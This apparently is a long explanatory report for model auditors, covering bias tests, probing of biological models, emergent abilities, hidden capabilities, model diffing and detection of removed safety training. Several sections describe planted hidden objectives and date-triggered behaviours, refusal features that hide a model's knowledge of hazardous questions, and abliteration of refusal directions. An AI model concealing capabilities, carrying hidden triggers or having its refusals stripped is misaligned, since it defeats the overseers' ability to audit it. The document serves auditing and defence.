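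Adding random noise to the vectors is a simple defence. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate reduced search quality by about 2% and cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. At 0.1, search stopped working. This is unsurprising, because for an embedding of length one with 768 coordinates, the noise would have a total length of about 2.8 (0.1 × √768). However, they trained the attack on clean embeddings. An auditor should test the defence against an attack trained on noisy ones, and check separately whether broad facts, such as the medical specialty, are still readable.

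### The word embedding association test

Embeddings can also carry social stereotypes into the systems that use them, such as a program that ranks job applications. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the standard measure, the word embedding association test (WEAT), in 2017. They based it on a psychological test that infers people's associations from their reaction times. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) summarises the finding that embeddings trained on large public text collections consistently reproduced the human biases known from the psychological test.

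The auditor picks two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a word w with A rather than B is

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B,

and the size of the effect is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

In this example with invented numbers, X contains two career words, Y two family words, A male names and B female names.

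| Word | Average cosine with male names | Average cosine with female names | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| executive (X) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| salary (X) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| home (Y) | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| wedding (Y) | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.14 |

The averages are 0.09 for X and −0.09 for Y, and the standard deviation is 0.099, so d = 0.18/0.099 = 1.8. The largest possible value of d is 2.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor divides the same target words into two equal groups in every possible way. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one. Four words allow only six divisions, so the p-value here is 1/6 even though the effect is nearly as large as it can be. Eight words per group allow 12,870 divisions, enough for a meaningful test.

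WEAT finds only the associations an auditor thinks to test. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) points out that an expert in the United States may not think of caste, and so may miss a bias against certain Indian surnames. It proposes generating the tests automatically from the embedding. People recruited online confirmed that the biases found this way largely matched human stereotypes.

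### Removing a direction doesn't remove the bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) tried to remove gender bias from word embeddings by estimating a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and projecting it out of every word that isn't gendered by definition. Zhao and colleagues (2018) instead trained embeddings to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users could then drop. Both methods greatly reduced bias as measured along the gender direction.

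Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained after debiasing. They took the 2,500 most male-biased and 2,500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict which group a word came from. On the other 4,000 words, accuracy was 98.3% before Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection and 88.9% afterwards. For Zhao and colleagues' method, accuracy was 98.7% on ordinary embeddings and 96.5% on those meant to be gender-neutral.

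This happens because words with similar stereotypes differ from other words in many ways. After the projection, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Suppose the first coordinate is gender and the second is caring work, with "nurse" at (−0.5, 0.8), "receptionist" at (−0.4, 0.7) and "captain" at (0.5, −0.6). Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves the second, which separates "nurse" and "receptionist" from "captain" just as well.

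Gonen and Goldberg also tested for bias with WEAT, using first names instead of gendered words such as "girl" and "brother". All three associations they tested remained significant after either treatment: gender with career and family, with mathematics and the arts, and with science and the arts.

The classifier was nonlinear and was tested only on strongly biased words, so a linear probe on ordinary words might do worse. But even without labels, clustering the 1,000 most biased words into two groups after the projection reproduced the original split with 92.5% accuracy. The result doesn't show how much a particular hiring system would discriminate, so an auditor has to measure that in the system itself.

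The lesson applies to any concept that a developer tries to project out. The projection always sets the score along the chosen direction to zero, so a score of zero is no evidence that the concept has been removed. An auditor has to train new classifiers, including nonlinear ones, on the altered vectors and test associations that the developer did not use to find the direction. Repeating the projection, as Elazar and colleagues did, solves only part of the problem and can damage other information.

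### Biological models trained without viruses

Some developers of biological models exclude dangerous material from the training data so that they should not have to remove it from the model later. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences, and genome models learn from DNA. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out viral sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Several studies have used probes to test what such models still represent.

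In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish proteins of human-infecting viruses from cellular proteins. They grouped 10,400 proteins by similarity and put each group entirely in the training, validation or test set, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a close relative. Viral proteins remained linearly separable in ESM3-open. When the cellular proteins all came from humans, the probes achieved an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every tested model with more than 35 million parameters, including ESM3-open.

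A probe can partly detect viral proteins just because they look unusual, even if the model has never seen viruses. In ESM3-open, the direction of greatest variation closely follows the model's uncertainty about a sequence, running from cellular proteins through viral ones to random strings.

Uncertainty is only part of the explanation, at least in models trained with some viral data. In the largest ESM2 model, uncertainty alone identified 27% of viral proteins at a 1% false positive rate, while the probe identified 88%. As with gender in word embeddings, the most obvious direction holds only part of the information. But a model that recognises a protein as viral does not necessarily represent what makes a virus dangerous.

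In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2 for more specific information. They used the model in two ways to predict how mutations affect proteins of human viruses, and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. Scores based on the model's output had an average rank correlation of 0.034 with the measurements, while a linear probe on its internal states reached 0.159, so an auditor who looked only at the output would have missed most of the signal. The probe's result was comparable to that of a protein model trained with viral data.

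The signal is still weak, and not all of it comes from biological training. The same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, reached about 0.10. The best layer of Evo 2 gave a correlation of 0.46 for the virulence of influenza strains in mice, and the best layer of Llama gave about 0.26. Picking the best of many layers inflates both figures. The split between training and test strains also did not separate close relatives, whereas Bigot and colleagues' split did. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 has probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filtering, but that its current abilities are limited and not readily exploitable.

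Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made the best comparison, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of the same design and size with and without viral proteins, so differences between the models should come mainly from the data. In the largest pair, with 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124. The loss was smaller in smaller models. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, so the average is a poor guide to other viral families.

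Filtering had much less effect on what probes could recover. Maiwald and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' attention weights to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. For viral proteins, filtering lowered the precision of these predictions by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in models with 150 million parameters or more. This information probably survives because viral proteins follow the same physics as other proteins when they fold, so a model can learn much of it from harmless sequences. The study trained only one model for each combination of size and data, and none of its measures translates directly into a risk of harm.

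Probes can also detect hazardous properties that developers did not filter out of the training data. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) used Evo 2 to detect antibiotic-resistance genes in bacterial DNA. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.888 and an attention probe reached 0.977. The study paired each resistance gene with another gene from the same genome, nearly always of similar length and chemical composition, which rules out several easy shortcuts. The result shows that the same representations can help defenders screen environmental samples. It is not evidence that filtering failed, because Evo 2's developers did not exclude bacteria.

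## Telling a real jump in capability from an effect of measurement

Tests of Evo 2 found only a weak ability to predict how mutations affect viruses. How long such a finding holds for later models depends on whether abilities grow steadily with model size or can appear with little warning.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper plots test scores against training compute and collects cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose.

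| Task | Near chance | Clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 models below 13 billion parameters | GPT-3, 13 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | Models of about 10 billion or fewer | Models of 70 to 280 billion |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Smaller Gopher models | Gopher, 280 billion |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | GPT-3, 175 billion | PaLM, 540 billion |

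The last case is a reason to be cautious about claims that a model lacks a capability. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might have caused its failure, but PaLM, which had the same general design, succeeded after Google scaled it up far enough.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and errors are independent. If the test gives credit only when every step is right, then

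accuracy ≈ p^L.

For an answer with ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Whole answer right | At least one right answer in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | nearly 100% |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 82% | nearly 100% |

Raising the accuracy per step from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than three points to the score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true score of 0.1% will most likely get nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so it looks incapable.

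Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The share of fully correct answers jumped at the largest model. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer), performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance.

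*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a well-known example in which scores on three-digit addition were 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, or 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy per digit then rose by about 19 points per doubling in size between the first two models and 13 between the last two. The apparent jump from 8% to 80% is therefore compatible with progress that was already slowing.

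Multiple-choice tests have only one step, but they also have a threshold. A model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability and no credit otherwise, so a small shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grading. That figure would be less striking if most of the tests used those two measures anyway.

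Assuming that errors at different steps are independent is a strong assumption. If a model got every step right on 90% of ten-step questions and every step wrong on the rest, its accuracy per step would be 0.9, but it would answer 90% of the questions correctly, not the 35% that independence predicts. Graded measures can mislead too. Writing 9,237 or 4,238 instead of 4,237 may count as one error each, although the first is off by 5,000 and the second by 1. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that token edit distance correlated poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task, so a forecast of edit distance would do little to predict how often a model solves the task.

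Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models gave the right answer a higher probability even while their scores stayed flat. They pointed out that this improvement does not predict the scale at which scores will rise. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

### When only a complete answer is useful

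A jump in complete answers matters even when progress per step is smooth, because someone who wants working software, or a working weapon, needs all the steps to be right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability that is emergent under a binary measure still counts as emergent if a finer measure shows steady growth. An auditor needs both measures, the finer one for forecasting and the binary one for judging what people can do with the model.

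The score for a single attempt may understate the danger. If an attacker can easily check whether an answer works, a model that is right 2.8% of the time has a 94% chance of producing at least one working answer in 100 independent attempts. Repeated attempts don't help someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, or for whom each failed attempt is expensive.

### Induction heads

The best-documented sudden change inside language models happens early in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and studied their attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If A was followed by B and A appears again, the head makes B more likely.

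Induction takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about the preceding token into each position. The second attends to an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position as the prediction. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model with induction heads gets better at completing "Dursleys" after the name has appeared once. It also gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier.

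Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its prediction loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the benefit rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A benefit of 0.4 nats means perplexity is about a third lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models was the first 1% to 2% of training. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much benefit from context.

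To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers altered the architecture so that each head could mix information from the current and previous positions, which lets a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models then learned to use context, and deeper models did so earlier than before. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from context. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational and comes from as few as 15 snapshots per training run.

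Prediction loss gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this change. But the jump occurred over training time, and the benefit afterwards was about the same in models of very different sizes, so it is not evidence that abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. A sharp transition also doesn't require every component to change abruptly. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp transition.

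A sudden change can also be predictable. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length would make the head take about four times as long to appear.

### Thresholds in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Two models with the same loss performed about equally well, even when one was much larger and the other had been trained on more text.

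On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. The exam questions still showed thresholds when scored by the probability given to the correct option. The Brier score also improved faster once the loss fell below 2.2, but it was already improving before then.

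This is good evidence that a graded measure does not always remove a threshold. But Du and colleagues reported graded measures only for the exam questions, and the ten-step calculation applies most directly to the mathematical problems, where an answer depends on several steps. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to their text and tokenizer, so an auditor can't use it as a warning level for another family of models.

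Some capability thresholds come from a model's architecture. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A shallower model would fail however the task was scored, but this does not show that the jumps in large commercial models have the same cause.

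### Variation between training runs

Most studies of scaling train one model at each size, so a jump could reflect luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 models at each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that handled the longer numbers well and those that failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size could see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

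The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. There was also a real minimum size below which no run succeeded, but most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that a model of that size cannot learn a task. If one run in ten succeeds, an auditor needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Training large language models hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B and continued training it from 80 random starting points. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, one group of models scored near 0% and the other at least 25%, the level of guessing. The models near 0% had failed to learn to answer in the multiple-choice format. Much of an apparent jump in knowledge on such a test may therefore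 come from a model learning the answer format.

Ordinary pretraining seems less erratic. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten runs at each of five model sizes, found training largely stable, with some exceptions. But runs that follow the same overall pattern can still differ a lot in detail. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which small models do worse than chance because they favour a name that has already appeared twice. All nine runs went through this stage, but accuracy fell to 14.7% in one run and only to 36.3% in another. An auditor who tested a single checkpoint from that stage would have badly misjudged how the model would perform later in training.

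Very small models may have transitions too. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Measures such as word length and the number of correctly spelled words pointed to a distinct transition early in training that the loss curves did not show. They regard this as evidence of a real reorganisation because they used several continuous measures. However, a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so, as in the ten-step calculation, steady progress on individual letters could produce a fairly sudden increase in correct words.

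A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out a sudden jump in capability. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which models learn many separate skills, each quite suddenly but at different times, so the average loss still falls smoothly.

### Two surprises from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

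The model was the same in both November runs, so the difference of about 30 points came from the setup. If the standard setup stayed the same, the rise from under 1% to 70.3% on it came mainly from changes in the models. Those changes could include training on similar puzzles as well as better general reasoning. Testing the March models on an adapted setup would show how much of their failure was due to the setup. Two scores eight months apart cannot show whether progress in between was sudden.

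The other surprise was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and puts the model's skill at exploiting software flaws about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch AI found the gain in discovering flaws much less clear. Reported flaws rose sharply, but so did spending on the search, so part of the increase may have come from more searching.

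The choice of test also matters. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges (self-contained hacking puzzles) and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Steady progress could produce this pattern. If reliability per step rises from 90% to 95%, the success rate on a 20-step attack triples, from 12% to 36%.

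Later comparisons make Mythos's lead look smaller. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) mentions outside tests suggesting that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for security work, was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend after allowing for the time that had passed and for developers' renewed ability to build larger models, but still thinks Mythos crossed a threshold at which its hacking abilities became dangerous. The evidence best supports the view that Mythos's skill at writing exploits improved by more than the trend predicted, while the surge in discovered flaws was partly due to the setup.

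### A procedure for the auditor

The auditor should start with a graded measure, such as the share of steps completed or the probability given to the right answer, and report it alongside the rate of complete successes. If the graded measure does not predict complete success in models that already have the ability, it is the wrong one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them, because question difficulty, prompt wording and worked examples can each create or hide an apparent jump.

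The auditor should next test each model between the one that fails and the one that succeeds, including saved training checkpoints, on enough questions to reveal a low success rate. By the 3/n rule, detecting a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions. If the setup has also changed, the auditor should run the old and new models on both setups, with the same limits on time, spending and human help.

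Repeating the training with several random seeds shows whether the jump depends on chance. For a large model, this usually means training smaller versions or retraining a few layers, and the results may not fully carry over to the original model. If the auditor has only one run, the report should say so and not present the size at which that run succeeded as a fixed threshold.

Any forecast needs a stated range because small errors grow quickly when an answer has many steps. A forecast accuracy of 87% to 93% per step becomes 25% to 48% for a ten-step answer. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes small models on a task and uses the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation will have the ability. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took about 13 times as much computation as the 13-billion version, so a forecast of that kind from the smaller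 model would not have reached it. Internal signs sometimes precede an ability, but researchers have nearly always identified them only after the ability appeared. Until researchers have used such signs to predict new abilities, the auditor should state the largest amount of training computation that the forecast covers and repeat the tests before a developer exceeds it.

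## Finding abilities and knowledge that behaviour does not show

A model can have an ability and still fail every ordinary test of it, because the usual prompts don't trigger the ability or because later training has suppressed it. Auditors look for these hidden abilities by changing the model's activations, training it further, or comparing it with an earlier version.

### Image models that could do more than their prompts showed

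*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) studied small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The models were trained on 32-pixel-wide images of large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 of each. They were then tested on producing small blue circles, a combination they had never seen. The prompts were short vectors that gave the colour and size, and a separately trained classifier judged the results.

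At first, the models produced images for the new prompt that resembled one of the training classes, and which class depended on whether the training images differed more in colour or in size. At intervals during training, the researchers also tried to get a small blue circle by either adding a component for a concept such as "blue" to the model's activations or exaggerating the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its RGB values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

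Both methods worked consistently from about 6,000 training steps onwards. With the ordinary prompt, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never succeeded.

Park and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to vary colour and size independently, and later learns to connect the prompt with that ability. To test this, they inserted a fully trained model's prompt-processing component into earlier checkpoints. With this component, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same training step as the interventions had.

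Interventions such as adding "blue" to the activations failed before about 6,000 steps, so they relied on something the model had learned by then and did not simply give it the answer. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy curve showed when the model learned it.

The researchers found a similar gap with photographs of celebrities. The training data contained no women wearing hats. Interventions on the model's internals produced such images from around 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still did not after 2 million.

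Park and colleagues studied small generative models with two or three concepts, and most of the images were synthetic. They only hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities suddenly. They note that real concepts often form hierarchies or depend on relations between things, which their experiments did not cover.

Language models can similarly fail to produce something they have learned. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model had learned facts from declarative sentences but gave none of them when the request was formatted as a list. Replacing one internal state with the state that the declarative form produces raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%, while a random state of the same size did not raise it. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on declarative requests from 99.7% to 2.3%. An auditor could also have found these facts without internal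 access, because rewording the request to end in "is" raised accuracy to 94.8%.

Safety training can suppress knowledge too. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user planned to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, which is about chance. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal, which together kept attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Turning down one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, but it shows how a model that has the answers to a test of hazardous knowledge could still score at chance.

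### Internal measures that move before test scores

Park and colleagues found the hidden phase by intervening at many checkpoints. A progress measure is an internal quantity that changes before test performance does, so an auditor could in principle track it throughout training.

The clearest example is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered those pairs correctly but failed on the rest. Thousands of training rounds later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly, a pattern researchers call grokking.

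The finished network's sines and cosines have only a few frequencies w = 2πk/113. It combines two numbers a and b using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. A single frequency does not separate the candidates well. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. When the scores are added over the five frequencies that the network used, the wrong answer gets 1.4 and the correct answer gets 5.

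The researchers used these five frequencies to define two measures of progress. The restricted loss is the network's error when they keep only those frequencies in its output. It falls as the trigonometric method improves, even if memorised answers still interfere. The excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when they remove those frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on the trigonometric method, because memorised answers do not depend on these particular frequencies.

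The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 rounds. Between then and about round 9,400, its performance on unseen pairs barely improved, but the excluded loss rose steadily, which means the new method was already forming. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only over the next 4,600 rounds or so, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Park and colleagues contrast this gradual build-up with their own results, in which the ability appeared suddenly even when they intervened on the model's internals.

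Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only because they had analysed the finished network. A network trained from a different random seed may use other frequencies, so someone would have to find them again even for the same task. An auditor who wants a warning about an unknown ability has no finished network to analyse.

Work on larger language models has so far described learning more than predicted it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises research on how models learn new facts during continued pretraining. A rough and inefficient circuit forms quickly, then its structure settles and further training makes it more efficient. Measures of the circuit's structure change fast in the first phase and slowly in the second. They could serve as progress measures, but someone has to know which fact to follow. Kendiukhov lists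 scaling and automating such methods among the field's main challenges. Barez and colleagues still class the work on modular addition among studies of toy models.

### Forecasting from fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can help forecast how capable a model must be to do a task when prompted, even if nobody understands the mechanism. Snell and colleagues (2024) observed that a model too weak to do a task when prompted may succeed after training on examples of it, and that more examples allow weaker models to succeed. They measured how the minimum capability needed changes with the number of training examples, then extrapolated to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

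Suppose models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of a task succeed at it if their pretraining loss has fallen to 2.4. With 1,000 examples the loss must fall to 2.3, and with 100 it must fall to 2.2. Extending the pattern to ten examples gives 2.1, so an auditor would expect the ability to appear under ordinary prompting in the first model whose loss falls to about 2.1, even if no such model exists yet.

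The published forecasts covered standard tests such as exam questions and school mathematics. A developer could stay within the forecasts' fourfold range of training computation by fine-tuning a checkpoint saved a quarter of the way through a large training run. The method needs examples of the task with correct answers, so it cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought of. To forecast a dangerous ability, someone would have to collect hazardous examples and train a model on them.

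### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor who has a version of the model from before a stage of training can concentrate on what changed, which researchers call model diffing. Anthropic compares it to editing a new edition of an encyclopedia with a change tracker, which saves the editor from rereading the old entries. Model diffing works only if the earlier version is trustworthy, because a problem in both versions does not appear as a change.

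The simplest comparison subtracts one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and computed, for each of the first five token positions j,

δ(j) = average of [h(tuned, j) − h(base, j)],

using activations from the middle layer. They translated δ(j) into tokens with methods similar to the logit lens, and also added it to the tuned model's activations while the model wrote. One model had learned a preference for cats from training on nothing but number sequences. With δ(j) added, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a "cozy cat coffee".

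The researchers studied 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as treating a false claim as true or giving risky financial advice. An AI agent had to find out what each model had learned, and a grading model scored its answer from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic.

| What the agent could use | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
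| Conversation only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the models must have represented its topic regardless of the input. Minder and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always representing baking. When the researchers replaced the component along δ with the base model's value, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and better on ordinary text in two of them.

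This makes the 91% a poor guide to real audits. Adding just one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average score reached 2. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. An undesirable aim that a commercial model acquired during varied training would probably be much harder to find this way than one researchers planted with a narrow dataset.

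### Shared dictionaries of features

Subtracting activations gives a few average differences. To find changes in individual features, auditors need a common list of both models' features. A crosscoder provides this list. It is a single sparse dictionary trained on both models at once, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. A feature with a strong direction in only one model may be new. However, the sparsity penalty can make shared features look specific to one model, and each new pair of models needs a new dictionary.

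Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to avoid this repetition by training one dictionary on a panel of four models. To audit a new model, they run it and the panel on the same text. If z is the list of feature strengths computed from the panel and h the new model's activation, they fit only a linear map D so that D·z is as close to h as possible. They then train a second sparse autoencoder on what is left,

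r = h − D·z.

The first step measures how strongly the new model represents features the auditor has already interpreted. The second step is meant to find features missing from the panel.

Wu and Che tested this by planting hidden objectives in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, such as promoting an invented dessert brand or advocating Ptolemy's epicycles. In all six runs, the feature for the planted objective ranked first among the leftover features. Intervening on the mechanism stopped the planted behaviour completely without changing behaviour on matched control prompts. On Mistral, an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a crosscoder failed to rank the planted objective first. Wu and Che did not make that comparison on Qwen.

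They also found a group of features in Qwen that they had not planted and that was unusual compared with the panel. These features were for political text, including passages that justified emergency powers or closing media outlets during unrest. Steering along them changed how often Qwen refused political requests and how often it used law-and-order arguments, but did not change its responses to 100 unrelated prompts.

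Such a finding depends on which models are in the panel, as Wu and Che acknowledge. If all four panel models shared an undesirable behaviour, it would appear as a normal feature. The leftovers also contain much more than new features. The shared dictionary left unexplained 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations, 73% in Qwen's, and 31% to 53% even in the panel models'. A feature can therefore end up among the leftovers because the dictionary reconstructs it badly. The planted objectives came from small, narrow fine-tuning runs, so Minder and colleagues' warning probably applies to them too.

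### Changes in single neurons

If single neurons are as readable as some recent work suggests, auditors can compare two versions of a model without training a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version and found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pretraining. An existing description of a neuron can therefore help explain what the fine-tuned model has learned.

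A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the results of a blind test in which Claude Opus 5.5 audited 68 small sets of fine-tuned weights. Of these, 58 produced a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. The model examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Hidden behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 40% |
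| Also steering along the largest changes from fine-tuning | 61% |
| Also neuron readings | 75% |

The neuron readings added 14 points to the gain, and steering added the rest. One of the models talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts.

Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers, using descriptions of what each model had learned. The percentages cover only models that had a hidden behaviour. Before relying on the tool, an auditor would also need to know how often it reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

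### Checking whether someone removed the safety training

People who download an open model often want to know whether someone has removed its safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) introduces the Activation-based Model Scanner to check this. Safety training separates a model's activations for harmful content from those for harmless content. The scanner measures this gap in standard deviations and flags the model if the gap is too small. It also compares the direction associated with refusal to a reference.

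The study covers 14 model configurations, including some that people had "abliterated", which means editing the weights to suppress the refusal direction.

| Modification | Example | Gap, in standard deviations | Similarity of refusal direction | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training missing or removed | Base models, Dolphin variants | 0.5–1.4 | Not reported | Gap |
| Abliteration that shrinks the gap | Llama 3.1, abliterated | 3.33 | 0.30 | Gap |
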